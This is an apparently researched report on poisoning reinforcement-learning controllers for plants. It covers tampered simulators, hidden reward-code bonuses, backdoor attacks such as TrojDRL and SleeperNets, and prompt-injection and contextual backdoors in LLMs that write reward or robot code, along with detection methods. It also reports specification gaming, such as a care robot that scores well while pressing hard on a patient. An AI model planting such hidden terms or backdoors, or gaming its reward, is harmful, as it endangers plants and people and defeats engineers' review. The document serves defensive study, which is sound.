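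Ma and colleagues use the example of a simulated vehicle whose state is its position and velocity in two dimensions. The designer has 400 records, each containing a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The designer fits the dynamics to the states and actions, fits a quadratic penalty to the rewards, and computes the best policy for the fitted dynamics and penalty. With clean records, the controller drives the vehicle to the origin. Ma and colleagues altered the rewards so that the vehicle would stop one unit from the origin instead.

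The attack worked with very small changes to the rewards. The square root of the sum of squares was 0.73 for the changes to all 400 rewards, compared with 112.94 for the rewards themselves. The attack left the feedback gains essentially the same and moved only a constant term in the policy. The equivalent for the tank would be a controller that responds to disturbances perfectly but holds the level one unit too high, which a stability test would not detect.

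An attacker who can change only the rewards can teach such a designer only certain policies. Ma and colleagues show that the target must be the solution of a Riccati equation for the estimated dynamics and some permissible penalty. In the tank, with b correct at 1, the formula for k gives a value below 1 for every positive r, so no choice of weights can make the controller overshoot or become unstable. Changing b in the twin can raise k as high as 10 when r is 0.01, so an attacker who edits the dynamics file can produce dangerous gains that changing the reward weights can't.

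### When the twin is a neural network

Some twins have no b to inspect because they are surrogate models, which are fast approximations that engineers train on plant records or on the output of a slower simulator. A surrogate trained on a tank simulator with b = 0.5 would behave as if b were 0.5, and a controller trained in it would end up with a gain near 1.93. If the surrogate is a neural network, as is often the case, the altered value would be spread over its weights and nobody could read it.

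Research on such attacks is recent. *TRAP* (2026), which covers attacks on world models already in use, calls the security of model-based reinforcement learning "relatively underexplored". In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026) studied world models that a developer trains once and later updates with new data. The controller uses the model to predict the results of many action sequences and carries out the first action of the sequence with the best predicted result, so a wrong model can directly spoil every decision.

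The SWAAP attack has two stages. The attacker first searches for a model that leads to bad plans but predicts the next state almost as well as a clean one. The attacker then changes some of the records used to update the developer's model, so that ordinary training moves it toward the harmful one. In the main tests, the developer had trained a model on a million clean records and was updating it with 5,000 more, of which the attacker could change up to 10%. The attacker altered only the recorded next states, in the model's internal representation.

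Hu and colleagues tested SWAAP on 12 simulated tasks, such as running and picking up a cube. It reduced the return by between 4% and 25%, with a median of about 11%. In their abstract, they call this "substantial performance degradation", which fits some tasks better than others. Searching for a harmful model was not always more effective than changing the records at random. In a pushing task, random changes reduced the return by 17%, compared with 8% for SWAAP. The researchers chose settings that favored stealth, and the attack could do more damage when they relaxed them.

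Replacing the developer's model with the harmful one was usually far more effective. It reduced the return by 10% to 68%, with a median of about 36%. Hu and colleagues treat this as a reference point because their attacker has access only to the new data. But a supplier who delivers a finished surrogate can make this replacement, so these larger reductions are the relevant ones for a purchased twin.

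In a walking task, one common defense increased the damage. Before each training step, it discards the records that disagree most with a trusted model. Hu and colleagues suspect that it was removing clean records instead of altered ones. They tested mostly one type of world model and aimed only to lower performance, not to produce a chosen behavior. None of the tasks involved an industrial process.

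### Does training on many versions of the plant help?

Domain randomization helps a controller tolerate model error by minimizing the average penalty over many versions of the plant, while conventional robust control minimizes the worst penalty. *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2025) notes that averaging can give a less cautious controller that is still stable with high probability. *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (2026) lists masses, geometries and scaling factors as typical parameters to vary.

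In the tank example, randomizing b around a false value gives nearly the same gain as using the false value alone. If b is 0.5 in the twin and the engineers vary it by 20% either way, from 0.4 to 0.6, the gain with the lowest average penalty is about 1.91, compared with 1.93 without randomization. If b is 0.25 in the twin and they vary it by 20%, the gain is still about 3.5 and the level in the real tank diverges.

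A wider range of b helps a great deal. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) uses a mathematical form of domain randomization in which the chosen gain must stabilize every plant the designer might draw. For the tank, k must therefore be less than 2 divided by the largest b in the range. As long as the range includes the true value of 1, k stays below 2 and the real tank is stable, whatever value of b the twin uses.

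This protection can add little to the penalty. If the engineers draw b uniformly from 0.25 to 1.25, the gain that does best on average is about 1.19, and the real tank's penalty is only 4% higher than with a perfect model. Minimizing the worst penalty over the same range gives a gain of 1.33 and a penalty 13% higher than ideal. By comparison, the b = 0.5 controller's penalty is seven times the ideal.

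Fujinami and colleagues found a similar trade-off for unintentional errors. In simulations where designers had few records from which to estimate a linear plant, domain randomization and robust control both stabilized it with fewer experiments than a method that treated the estimate as exact. With more records, domain randomization performed as well as that method, while robust control improved more slowly. In their example of the plant that grows by 5% per step, robust control succeeds with any range between 0.3 and 1.8 that includes the true growth factor of 1.05. But robust control is hard to compute for large or nonlinear plants, which is one reason teams using neural networks tend to choose domain randomization.

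Fujinami and colleagues assume that the range probably contains the true plant, because the designer builds the range from honest measurements. An attacker can make that assumption false by shifting or narrowing the range. The range is often in the same configuration file as b, so one person may be able to edit both. Engineers get more protection if they set the range from a separate source, such as the valve maker's data sheet.

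Neither method helps much against a kind of change that the range doesn't cover. If the twin halves b only when the error is below −2.5, multiplying b everywhere by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2 still leaves b centered on 0.5 in that region. Randomizing physical parameters also wouldn't remove the false consequences in a Daze simulator, because Daze leaves the physics correct.

Xu and colleagues propose repairing the policy after training instead. Their method learns the general structure of the dynamics from several related systems, then uses a little experience from the real environment to identify that environment's parameters and adjust the policy. In a small grid world, two episodes were enough to restore good performance, even when half of the ten training systems had been poisoned. The repair assumes that the attacker changed only parameters and that the server combining knowledge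 from the training systems is trustworthy. For a plant, it would also require running a possibly poisoned controller, or some substitute, long enough to collect the measurements.

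## How can a reward function hide a second goal?

An attacker can change what a controller learns by editing the reward code, without changing the simulator's dynamics. Comparing the simulator with plant records would not reveal the edit. One added line can be enough, and the controller may behave normally except in the conditions the line covers.

### How engineers write control rewards

Most control rewards are sums of terms. Weighted penalties are the most common, and the tank's reward, −(x² + 0.01·u²), has two of them. Engineers may add a bonus, such as a fixed amount for every step in which the level stays near its target. They may also set limits, which are penalties that apply only past a threshold, such as a large deduction if the tank overflows. Shaping terms speed up training, for example by giving a small reward for each move toward the target.

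The size of an edit predicts its effect poorly, as these changes to the tank's reward show (with γ close to 1).

| Edit to the reward code | What the controller learns |
|---|---|
| Reverse the sign of the level penalty | To drive the level as far from the target as it can |
| Reverse the sign of the valve penalty | A gain of 1.01 instead of 0.99, which is almost no change |
| Convert the level error from centimeters to meters before squaring it | A gain of about 0.10, so an error takes about 46 steps to shrink to 1% of its size |
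| Add the term 2x | To hold the level 1 unit too high |
| Use a different reward when x is below −2.5 | Normal behavior until the water supply fails |

Anyone who tested the controller would notice the reversed level penalty at once. The unit conversion makes the level penalty 10,000 times smaller, so the valve penalty dominates and the controller becomes sluggish. An honest programmer could easily make that mistake. The term 2x is harder to notice because −x² + 2x equals 1 − (x − 1)², which is the original penalty with the target moved up by 1. As in the attack by Ma and colleagues, the gain does not change.

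### A bonus too small to see in the training curve

A condition on rare states is the hardest edit to notice, because even a small bonus can outweigh a large difference between two actions if it lasts. In the tank, let action A return the level to its target, and let action B hold it about 0.22 units too high from then on. B costs about 0.05 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total cost is

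0.05 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.05 / (1 − 0.99) = 5.

A loses only about 0.05 in total, so it scores about 5 more than B. Suppose someone adds a bonus of 0.05 for every step in which the level is at least 0.22 too high. Over the same period, B earns a total bonus of 5, which cancels A's advantage. A slightly larger bonus makes B the better choice.

Suppose also that the bonus applies only while a backup pump supplies the water, which happens in 1% of training steps. Collecting the bonus in all of those steps raises the average logged reward by only 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. The penalty for the wrong level, which is also logged, offsets nearly all of that increase. The training curve, a plot of the average reward over training, would look the same with or without the bonus.

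Even without the offset, a shift of 0.0005 would be very hard to detect. If rewards vary independently from step to step with a standard deviation of 1, an engineer who knew the correct average would need about 16 million steps to distinguish the shift from chance. Logging each term separately would make the tampering much easier to detect. During the backup-pump steps, the bonus would appear as a steady 0.05 and the level penalty as a steady −0.05, while both would be close to zero in an untampered run.

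A bonus this small can only encourage behavior that the honest reward penalizes lightly. The penalty for holding the level 1 unit too high is 1 per step, so encouraging that would take a bonus about 20 times larger. But some lightly penalized behavior may still affect the plant a great deal. For the same 0.05 per step, the controller could move the valve by 0.44 in alternating directions, keeping the level within 0.22 of its target. Over 1,000 steps the valve would travel 440 units, compared with about 2 units for correcting an error of 2.

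### Attacks that rewrite rewards during training

Research on reward poisoning has mostly studied attackers who change rewards during training. In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) presented what they describe as the first backdoor attacks on deep reinforcement learning. They trained agents to play six Atari games and added a small patch to a few of the screens as the trigger. On those screens, they set the reward to +1 if the agent took the target action and −1 otherwise.

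In attacks with a target action, altering 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%, made the players take that action 99% to 100% of the time when the patch was visible. In Breakout, a poisoned player lost a life after an average of 24 states with the patch, compared with 723 for a normal player.

Kiourti and colleagues considered two kinds of attacker. The first is a company that runs the training for a customer and can change states, actions and rewards. The second supplies a tampered training environment and can change only states and rewards. The second attacker did almost as well as the first in Breakout, where the player lost a life after 26 states. Someone who edits reward code is most like the second attacker.

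Fixed rewards don't always work, however. *UNIDOOR* tested them on 38 backdoor tasks built from six standard environments and found that results varied widely, with some attacks failing. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, NeurIPS 2024) proved that rewards of +c and −c can fail however large c is. In one of its examples, later rewards for another action outweigh the reward for the target action. In another, the learner takes a longer route to pass through more triggered states and collect more bonuses, so its normal behavior suffers.

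After an episode ends, their own attack, also called SleeperNets, estimates how much reward followed each step. In triggered steps, it subtracts this future reward, so the target action is best whatever happens later. It also corrects the reward for the preceding step to keep the value of ordinary states unchanged. In six tasks, including simulated driving and bitcoin trading, the attack success rate was 100%, and the benign return was at least 96.5% of normal. The version of TrojDRL that changes only states and rewards reached a 57.2% success rate in a highway-merging task. SleeperNets requires access to the training process, which Rathbun and colleagues assume the attacker controls, for example through a compromised server.

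The subtraction can also produce conspicuous rewards. In the Atari game Q*bert, honest rewards lie between 0 and 1, but SleeperNets and TrojDRL produced values as high as 6 and as low as −5. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024) shows that a simple check for rewards outside the honest range catches them without false alarms. Many training programs also clip rewards to a fixed range, which can disable the attacks. Neither measure would stop the tank's 0.05 bonus if the plant's honest rewards usually vary by more than that.

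The Q-Incept attack keeps the altered rewards within their normal range and also changes the recorded actions. After an episode, it picks steps in which the learner did well, adds the trigger to the stored observation and replaces the recorded action with the target action. The learning algorithm then credits the target action with a good result that another action produced.

Q-Incept's success rate was 100% in five of seven tasks, 93% in CAGE-2, a simulation of defending a computer network, and 62% in highway merging. SleeperNets and TrojDRL stayed below 6% in CAGE-2 and highway merging when their rewards were limited to the normal range. When Rathbun and colleagues stopped Q-Incept from changing recorded actions, its success rate in CAGE-2 stayed below 5%. Changing rewards within the normal range was therefore not enough on its own to plant the CAGE-2 backdoor.

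Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in RL*, changed only the rewards during training and tried to keep the changes as small as possible. In every training round, a neural network adjusted the rewards in the replay buffer, the store of recent experience the controller learns from. The triggers were unusual body positions, such as a head angle between 3° and 4° in the one-legged Hopper. These resemble plant conditions more than a patch on a screen does, although the researchers activated them after training by altering the observed angle.

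In the headline results, benign return fell by 2.18% in Hopper and 4.59% in Walker2D, a two-legged figure. With the trigger, return fell by 82.31% and 71.27%. The attack's strength was set differently for each task. At the Hopper setting, Walker2D lost 25.57% of its benign return, and at the Walker2D setting, Hopper lost 6.72%. An attacker would have to tune the strength for each task to get results like the headline ones. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that access to the training buffer is not always realistic.

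An attacker can also change the reward in response to the learner's progress. *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026), a study of wireless networks, describes an attacker who reverses the reward's sign or shrinks the reward whenever the learner has been doing well. Shrinking only the rewards for good performance can teach the learner to avoid performing well, whereas shrinking every reward by the same factor would leave the best policy unchanged.

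### What carries over to fixed reward code?

Someone who can edit the reward code but can't interfere with the training run has less power than these attackers. Ordinary reward code computes a reward from the state and action, and has no access to the learner's progress or stored experience.

| Attack | What it changes | When | Could fixed reward code do the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL | Observations and rewards, and actions in the stronger version | At each poisoned step | Yes for the reward rule, but something else must supply the trigger |
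| SleeperNets | Observations and rewards | After each episode | At best roughly, because the rewards depend on the current policy |
| Q-Incept | Observations, actions and rewards | After each episode | No, because it has to rewrite recorded actions |
| Attack by Zhang and colleagues | Rewards | In every training round | Possibly, if the final reward changes became part of the code |

All four papers tested attacks that write to rewards at run time, so their success rates do not apply directly to altered reward code. TrojDRL's reward rule is the easiest to write into reward code because it is a fixed rule. If the trigger is a plant condition that the simulator produces anyway, such as a failed water supply, the reward code can detect it without changes to the observations.

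Altered reward code is also harder to detect, in one respect, than rewards changed at run time. An engineer can detect run-time changes by recomputing the rewards from the original states and actions and comparing them with the rewards the learner received. This comparison won't reveal altered code, because the same altered code produces both sets of rewards.

The best theoretical evidence about fixed rewards comes from *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies tasks in which the rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of known features. It gives an exact test of whether an attacker can impose a chosen policy on such a task while changing the rewards less and less often as training continues. When an attacker can do this, one fixed, altered reward function is enough. That function leaves the rewards for the target policy's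 actions unchanged and makes every other action look worse.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tried the test on learned approximations of three simulated control tasks. The learner adopted the target policy in 97% to 100% of the cases classed as vulnerable, and the attack failed in 88% to 93% of those classed as robust. They caution that the classification may not hold for the original task, which is often more complicated than the approximation.

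The robust cases are consistent with the earlier result of Rakhsha and colleagues that an attacker who controls the rewards can always succeed. Their attacker can set the reward for each state and action separately, whereas the attacker here has to work with the given features and bounded weights. An operator might get similar protection by allowing only a few agreed terms in the reward code and limiting their weights. In the tank, for instance, a freely written extra term can make the controller overshoot even when b is correct, but positive weights alone can't.

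### The shaping theorem as a test

Some added terms are harmless, and a theorem from 1999 shows how to recognize them. Ng, Harada and Russell proved it in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add the following term to the reward for moving from s to the next state s′:

F = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

Adding F then leaves the best policies unchanged. In the discounted sum of F over a long run, the potential of each later state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Only −Φ of the starting state remains, and the controller can't change where it started. The theorem also shows that for any added term without this form, there is some plant and some original reward for which the term changes the best policy.

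In lecture slides on the theorem, Klassen (2016) gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per move and earns 100 at its goal. If someone adds 3 points for each move in the right direction, riding in circles forever earns more than reaching the goal. A potential-based version also deducts 3 points for each move back, so circling earns no net bonus. Klassen also cites a 1998 experiment in which a simulated bicycle rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters.

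A reviewer can apply the theorem by checking what a reward term adds when the state stays the same. A potential-based term F then equals −(1 − γ)·Φ(s), so the reviewer can solve for Φ. The tank's hidden bonus adds 0.05 per step while the level stays 0.22 too high and nothing while it stays on target. With γ = 0.99, a potential-based bonus would need Φ to be −5 at the high level and 0 on target. It would then deduct 0.99 × 5 = 4.95 when the level rose from the target to the high level. The hidden bonus makes no such deduction, so it is not potential-based.

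Failing the test is not evidence of sabotage, because most terms that engineers add to change a controller's behavior also fail it, including the tank's penalty on valve movement. The test is more useful for terms labeled as shaping. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of robot locomotion, compares two ways of writing a tracking reward. The direct version rewards the robot at every step for being close to its target, while the potential-based version rewards it for getting closer. Only the potential-based version is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

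Small errors can invalidate the guarantee. If a programmer forgets the γ and writes Φ(s′) − Φ(s), a discount factor of 0.99 leaves an extra reward of 0.01·Φ(s′) at every step. For a state with a potential of 5, that is 0.05 per step, the same as the hidden bonus. Short episodes cause a similar problem, because if training cuts an episode off after 100 steps, 37% of the last state's potential is still in the total.

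The test also does not check the original reward, only the term added to it. Under the theorem, the best policy stays the same, but a learning algorithm may not find it. A badly scaled potential can slow training.

### Measuring the distance between two reward functions

If engineers have a trusted earlier version of the reward code, they can compare it with the current version as a whole. Subtracting one set of rewards from the other can mislead them. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that multiplying all rewards by a large positive number changes every value without changing which policies are better. But if all rewards are tiny, reversing their signs hardly changes the values and makes the worst policy the best.

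Testing the trained controller can mislead engineers too. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers outcome A to B and B to C, while the reward function ranks them A, C, B. The controller goes to A and passes the test. If A later becomes unavailable, it goes to C, the user's least preferred outcome.

Their alternative, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), compares two reward functions without training a controller. It removes any potential-based shaping from both, samples many transitions and computes the correlation ρ between the two sets of rewards. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

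EPIC is not sensitive enough to rule out the tank's hidden bonus. If the honest rewards have a standard deviation of 1 and the bonus applies in 1% of the sampled transitions, the distance is only about 0.0025. Gleave and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much reward a controller can lose when it trains on the wrong function. With a discount factor of 0.99, that limit is 1,600 times the distance, multiplied by the overall size of the rewards and by a factor for how well the sample covers the transitions that matter. Even if the reward size and the coverage factor are both 1, a distance of 0.0025 allows a loss of up to 4, which is most of A's advantage over B. If the sample contains no backup-pump steps, the bonus does not affect the distance, and the limit doesn't apply.

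*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that EPIC evaluates learned reward functions outside their training conditions, where their values are inaccurate. This inaccuracy matters less for handwritten reward code, which computes an exact value for any input.

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) takes the plant's dynamics into account. Its distance is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues prove that this distance bounds the worst possible loss from above and below. In their tests on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, the correlation with the actual loss was 0.86 for a standard version of STARC and 0.78 for EPIC.

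However, STARC's estimates can be noisy in continuous tasks. In a simulated robot-arm task, the true distance between a reward function and a harmlessly shaped copy was 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimate was 1.26 for a reward with a second target and 1.71 for the exact opposite reward. These estimates rank the three rewards correctly, but an engineer could not detect a small hidden bonus against that much noise. STARC also needs samples of the dynamics, and if they come from a tampered simulator, the distance describes the tampered plant instead of the real one.

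Both methods depend on an untampered reference. If someone altered the reward code before the first version was saved, a comparison with that version won't reveal the change. Gleave and colleagues suggest taking reward functions built by different methods and grouping those that agree, since a large group is more likely to be correct. At a plant, two engineers could work independently to write the reward from the same specification.

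### Removing terms and scoring rare states by hand

Engineers without a trusted reference can remove one reward term at a time, retrain the controller and compare its actions with the original's. They need to include rare states. Removing the hidden bonus would hardly change the tank's average return, but the controller would hold the level 0.22 lower when the backup pump was running.

Removing one term at a time and retraining takes at least ten extra runs for a reward with ten terms, plus repeats, because two runs with the same reward can also differ by chance. This method can miss terms that matter only in combination, and testing every pair would take another 45 runs. It also works poorly if the hidden condition is inside a legitimate term. For example, the level penalty might drop to zero whenever the backup pump is running. Removing the whole penalty would ruin the controller whether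 or not the pump was running, so the test wouldn't reveal the pump's role.

An engineer can check how reward code scores rare states without training a controller. The engineer lists unusual situations, writes down which outcomes should score higher in each, and runs the code on them. With the backup pump running, a level on target should score higher than a level 0.22 too high. The altered code gives both a score of about 0, so the engineer would know that something was wrong. Standard software tools can show which lines of code these examples ran, and the engineer can add an example for any condition they didn't reach.

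This method can miss a situation that nobody thought to list, especially if the reward is a neural network with no readable conditions. It can also miss problems that arise only over a sequence of steps. Each of the bicycle's bonuses looks reasonable by itself, and the mistake shows up only in the score for a full circle. Small changes spread over many states are also hard to detect. In a pole-balancing task, the attack by Zhang and colleagues changed rewards in triggered states by about a third as much as a rule like TrojDRL's, because it also changed rewards slightly in ordinary states. An engineer who scored only the rare states would see only part of the change.

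## What changes when a language model writes the reward code?

An engineer who finds an odd term in reward code can usually ask the colleague who wrote it. Since 2023, however, researchers have often had a large language model (LLM) write the reward function. The LLM may write hundreds of versions for one controller, and software usually selects one by score. To find out why that version contains a certain term, an operator has to examine the prompt, the files included in it, the LLM itself and how the software scored the versions.

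### From a task description to a trained controller

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, described the loop that most later methods follow. For the toy tank, it would work like this:

1. The engineers give the LLM a task description, such as "keep the level on target with little valve movement", and the simulator's source code without any existing reward.
2. The LLM writes several candidate reward functions in Python and lists the terms of each one separately.
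3. A training program trains a policy on each candidate.
4. A success measure written by a person, such as the average level error, gives each policy a score.
5. The program returns the best candidate to the LLM, along with its score and a record of how each term changed during training. The LLM writes revised versions, and the cycle repeats.

In Eureka's tests, GPT-4 wrote 16 candidate reward functions in each of five rounds, and the team ran the whole search five times, for a total of 400 per task. The generated rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks, with an average normalized improvement of 52%. Without the record of separate terms, the average score on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%.

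### When the LLM also defines success

Eureka still needs a person to write the success measure. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) presents LEARN-Opt, which needs neither a human-written measure nor the simulator's source code. It starts from a written description of the system and its objective. After policies have been trained on the first candidate reward functions, an LLM proposes a success measure and writes code that uses it to rank the policies. LEARN-Opt does this three times, producing three "analyzers" that vote on the best candidate in each round.

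Cardenoso and Caarls ran LEARN-Opt and Eureka ten times each on five simulated tasks, with five rounds of eight candidates per run. They then trained new policies on each run's final reward function, with random seeds that the search had not used, and scored the policies using measures they had written themselves.

| Task and measure | Original reward | Eureka, average run | Eureka, best run | LEARN-Opt, average run | LEARN-Opt, best run |
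|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole, squared error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.02 | 4.52 | 5.59 | 3.40 |
| Quadcopter, distance from goal (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Four-legged robot, speed (higher is better) | 7.04 | 5.55 | 7.82 | 5.30 | 8.07 |
| Humanoid, speed (higher is better) | 5.79 | 3.99 | 5.90 | 4.46 | 5.42 |
| Opening a cabinet, share of steps open (higher is better) | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.52 |

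The average run of either system did worse than the original reward on every task. LEARN-Opt's best run beat the original on four of the five, though only slightly for the quadcopter. But Cardenoso and Caarls used their own measures to identify the best runs, and a team without its own measures could not have identified them this way. Eureka looks weaker here than in its original tests, perhaps because Cardenoso and Caarls used a small, cheap LLM and half as many candidates per round.

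### What LLMs do in energy and process control

LLMs can contribute to reinforcement learning without writing reward code. *Tutorial on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Networks* (Cai, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes four roles for them: interpreting the state, designing rewards, making decisions and generating material such as simulated experience.

The reward can depend on an LLM even when people write the code. In *LLM-Enhanced Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-in-the-Loop Calibration*, Tu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained controllers for optimal power flow, the task of meeting electricity demand cheaply within the grid's limits. Their reward code penalizes generation cost and violated limits. At intervals, an LLM reads the latest state, action and result, and scores how well the step followed operating rules written in plain language. The training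 program adds this score to the reward and reuses it until the next one arrives. An expert can correct doubtful scores or the scoring instructions.

On a simulated 30-node grid, the controller violated 7.41% of limits without the LLM, 4.26% with it and 2.53% when an expert also reviewed the scores. On a 118-node grid, the figures were 9.61%, 9.33% and 8.29%. Adding expert review to the LLM raised operating costs by about 10% on the smaller grid and 25% on the larger one. Tu and colleagues used only one random seed, so the small differences on the larger grid may be due to chance.

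An engineer who read only the reward code of such a controller would miss part of the reward. Anyone who could edit the LLM's scoring instructions could change what the controller learns without touching the code. To reconstruct the reward, an investigator would need those instructions, the exact version of the LLM, every score it returned and every correction the expert made.

In *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026), an LLM adds experience to the controller's replay buffer every 200 training steps. *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (2026) uses LLM agents to tune conventional controllers and warns that a better reward score does not ensure a safe or robust controller. The closest recent work on generated rewards is *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026), in which an LLM agent directs the search. The agent outperformed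 five scripted methods on robots and other computer-controlled physical systems, but none of the tests used a working plant.

### Honest mistakes

An LLM can write a bad reward term without any tampering. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, found two common mistakes in rewards that an LLM wrote in one attempt. One is "reward flooding", in which small bonuses add up to so much that the learner has little reason to finish the task. The other is misreading the simulator's variables. In the tank, an LLM might mistake the error x for the water height and, knowing the target height is 5, penalize (x − 5)². The controller would then hold the level 5 units too high.

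Such mistakes can make adding a generated reward worse than adding none. In a small maze with lava, learners succeeded 64.4% of the time with only the task's own reward and 38.2% of the time when the LLM's rewards were added. Wang and colleagues therefore added automatic warnings, such as one for when the reward is high but the success rate is low, and had the LLM revise its code. In a harder maze with a locked door, learners succeeded 2.3% of the time without added rewards and 97.6% of the time with the revised ones.

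Much of that gain came from telling the LLM about common mistakes. When Wang and colleagues gave the LLM that advice from the start, revision made no statistically reliable difference in any of six comparisons. The warnings produced false alarms in running tasks, which have no clear point of success. They would also miss the tank's hidden bonus for a high level during backup-pump operation, because both the total reward and the success rate would look normal.

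### A flawed measure of success

Even if the LLM interprets the task correctly, the loop can select a bad reward because the success measure is incomplete. Suppose the tank's engineers score each policy by the share of steps in which the level stays within 0.25 of its target. A controller that swings the valve back and forth by 0.44, keeping the level within 0.22 of the target, gets a perfect score while wearing out the valve. Because the score doesn't measure valve wear, the loop can select a reward that teaches this behavior.

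*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) found similar failures when it compared six reward-writing methods on simulated robots. Nine of the 67 humanoid policies earned more than 75% of the available score for walking or crawling, but human raters judged all nine unnatural. There were only two raters, both researchers on the project. Two hand-programmed policies scored about as well by hopping backward or rocking in place. In a simulated care task, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

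Watching the robot doesn't reliably reveal such problems. The raters' judgments of whether a robot had completed its task correlated well with the benchmark score for tabletop tasks (0.78), but weakly for care tasks (0.36) and humanoids (0.26). Video doesn't show contact force, and video of the tank's level wouldn't show valve wear.

The success measure therefore needs the same protection as the reward code. An attacker who could edit it might steer the loop toward a harmful reward without changing the prompt or the LLM. In LEARN-Opt, the LLM writes both the rewards and the measures, so a misleading system description could corrupt both in a common-mode failure.

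### Tampering with the prompt, the files or the LLM

An attacker could also try to make the LLM write a harmful reward term, for example by tampering with its prompt. According to *RF-Agent* (2026), methods that use an LLM to write reward code share a basic prompt that contains the LLM's role, information about the environment and advice on formatting the code. Eureka takes the environment information from the simulator's source code, so the simulator's supplier also writes part of the prompt. Its script copies only the parts that define states and actions, which leaves less unneeded text in the prompt.

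*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reviews attacks in which untrusted text takes control of an LLM's output, and finds that defenses that work only on the text don't reliably stop sophisticated attacks. The LLM may also come with a backdoor. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) describes attacks that alter an LLM or its training data so that the LLM inserts insecure code into working programs.

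The most relevant experiment concerns programs that control robots directly. In *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) put poisoned examples into the prompts of an LLM that writes such programs. When a request contained certain ordinary words, the LLM wrote a program with a dormant defect that activated when the robot saw a particular object. The attack succeeded 82.5% of the time in a household benchmark and 83.3% in a manipulation benchmark. The LLM also wrote defective programs for 7.5% and 6.7% of requests without those words. Normal performance fell only slightly.

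The defect was inside an attacker-supplied function that the generated programs called, so a reviewer who read only the LLM's own lines would have missed it. Liu and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo for these tests, so the success rates may not apply to current LLMs. The rates also don't apply directly to reward code, which affects a controller only through training.

The closest example of a planted reward term is one that people wrote for a chatbot. *Taken out of context* (2023) describes a reward that scores the positive tone of a reply between 0 and 1, then adds 10 if the reply is in German. There appears to be no published study of a hidden term planted in LLM-written reward code for a controller.

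Such a term is probably more likely to survive the loop if the attacker tampers with the prompt than if they tamper with a single candidate. Suppose one of the tank's 16 candidates contains the hidden bonus and the candidates are otherwise equally good. If the success measure can't detect the bonus, that candidate has a 1 in 16 chance of winning the round, and even if it wins, the LLM might remove the bonus when it revises the code. But if a tampered prompt puts the bonus into all 16, the winner will contain it, and the same prompt can put the bonus back in every later round.

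### How much review does generated code get?

Reviewers can at least read generated reward code. *EvoNav* (2026), a system that designs rewards for robot navigation, represents each reward as Python code partly because people can read its separate terms. If the controller trains on the final reward from the beginning, reviewers need to read only that reward closely. But some methods start each round from a policy trained in an earlier one, so discarded rewards may also have shaped the controller, and reviewers would need to see those too.

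Automatic scoring makes this review easy to skip, because the loop can produce a working controller without anyone reading the code. Eureka's records of each reward term can help, but only if someone looks at the rare conditions separately, because an average over all training steps would hide a bonus like the tank's.

Engineers can also regenerate the reward with a clean prompt and a different LLM, then compare the versions. Large differences are likely even if no one has tampered with the reward. In one maze task, Wang and colleagues found that the standard deviation of success rates was 47.5 percentage points between generated rewards, but only 0.3 points between training runs. Some of Eureka's best rewards correlated negatively with the human experts' versions. A measure of reward distance would therefore flag many rewards that had not been tampered with.

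It is more informative to look for situations in which two versions rank outcomes differently. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), which concerns code that scores language models during training, recommends testing such code on many automatically generated inputs (fuzzing) before training and comparing strict and permissive versions. For the tank, a program could generate 10,000 situations, half of them with the backup pump running, and list those in which one version gives a higher reward for a level on target and the other gives a higher reward for a level 0.22 too high. This would reveal the hidden bonus if only one version had it, but both might have it if both LLMs had read the same altered simulator file.

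Wang and colleagues let their reward functions store information between steps, so that a learner could receive a bonus only once per episode. Because such a reward can depend on what happened earlier, a reviewer has to test whole sequences rather than single situations. Wang and colleagues also ran the generated code in a restricted environment that allowed little beyond basic arithmetic. A similar restriction could prevent reward code from calling an unapproved function like the one in Liu and colleagues' attack, but it wouldn't stop a harmful formula.

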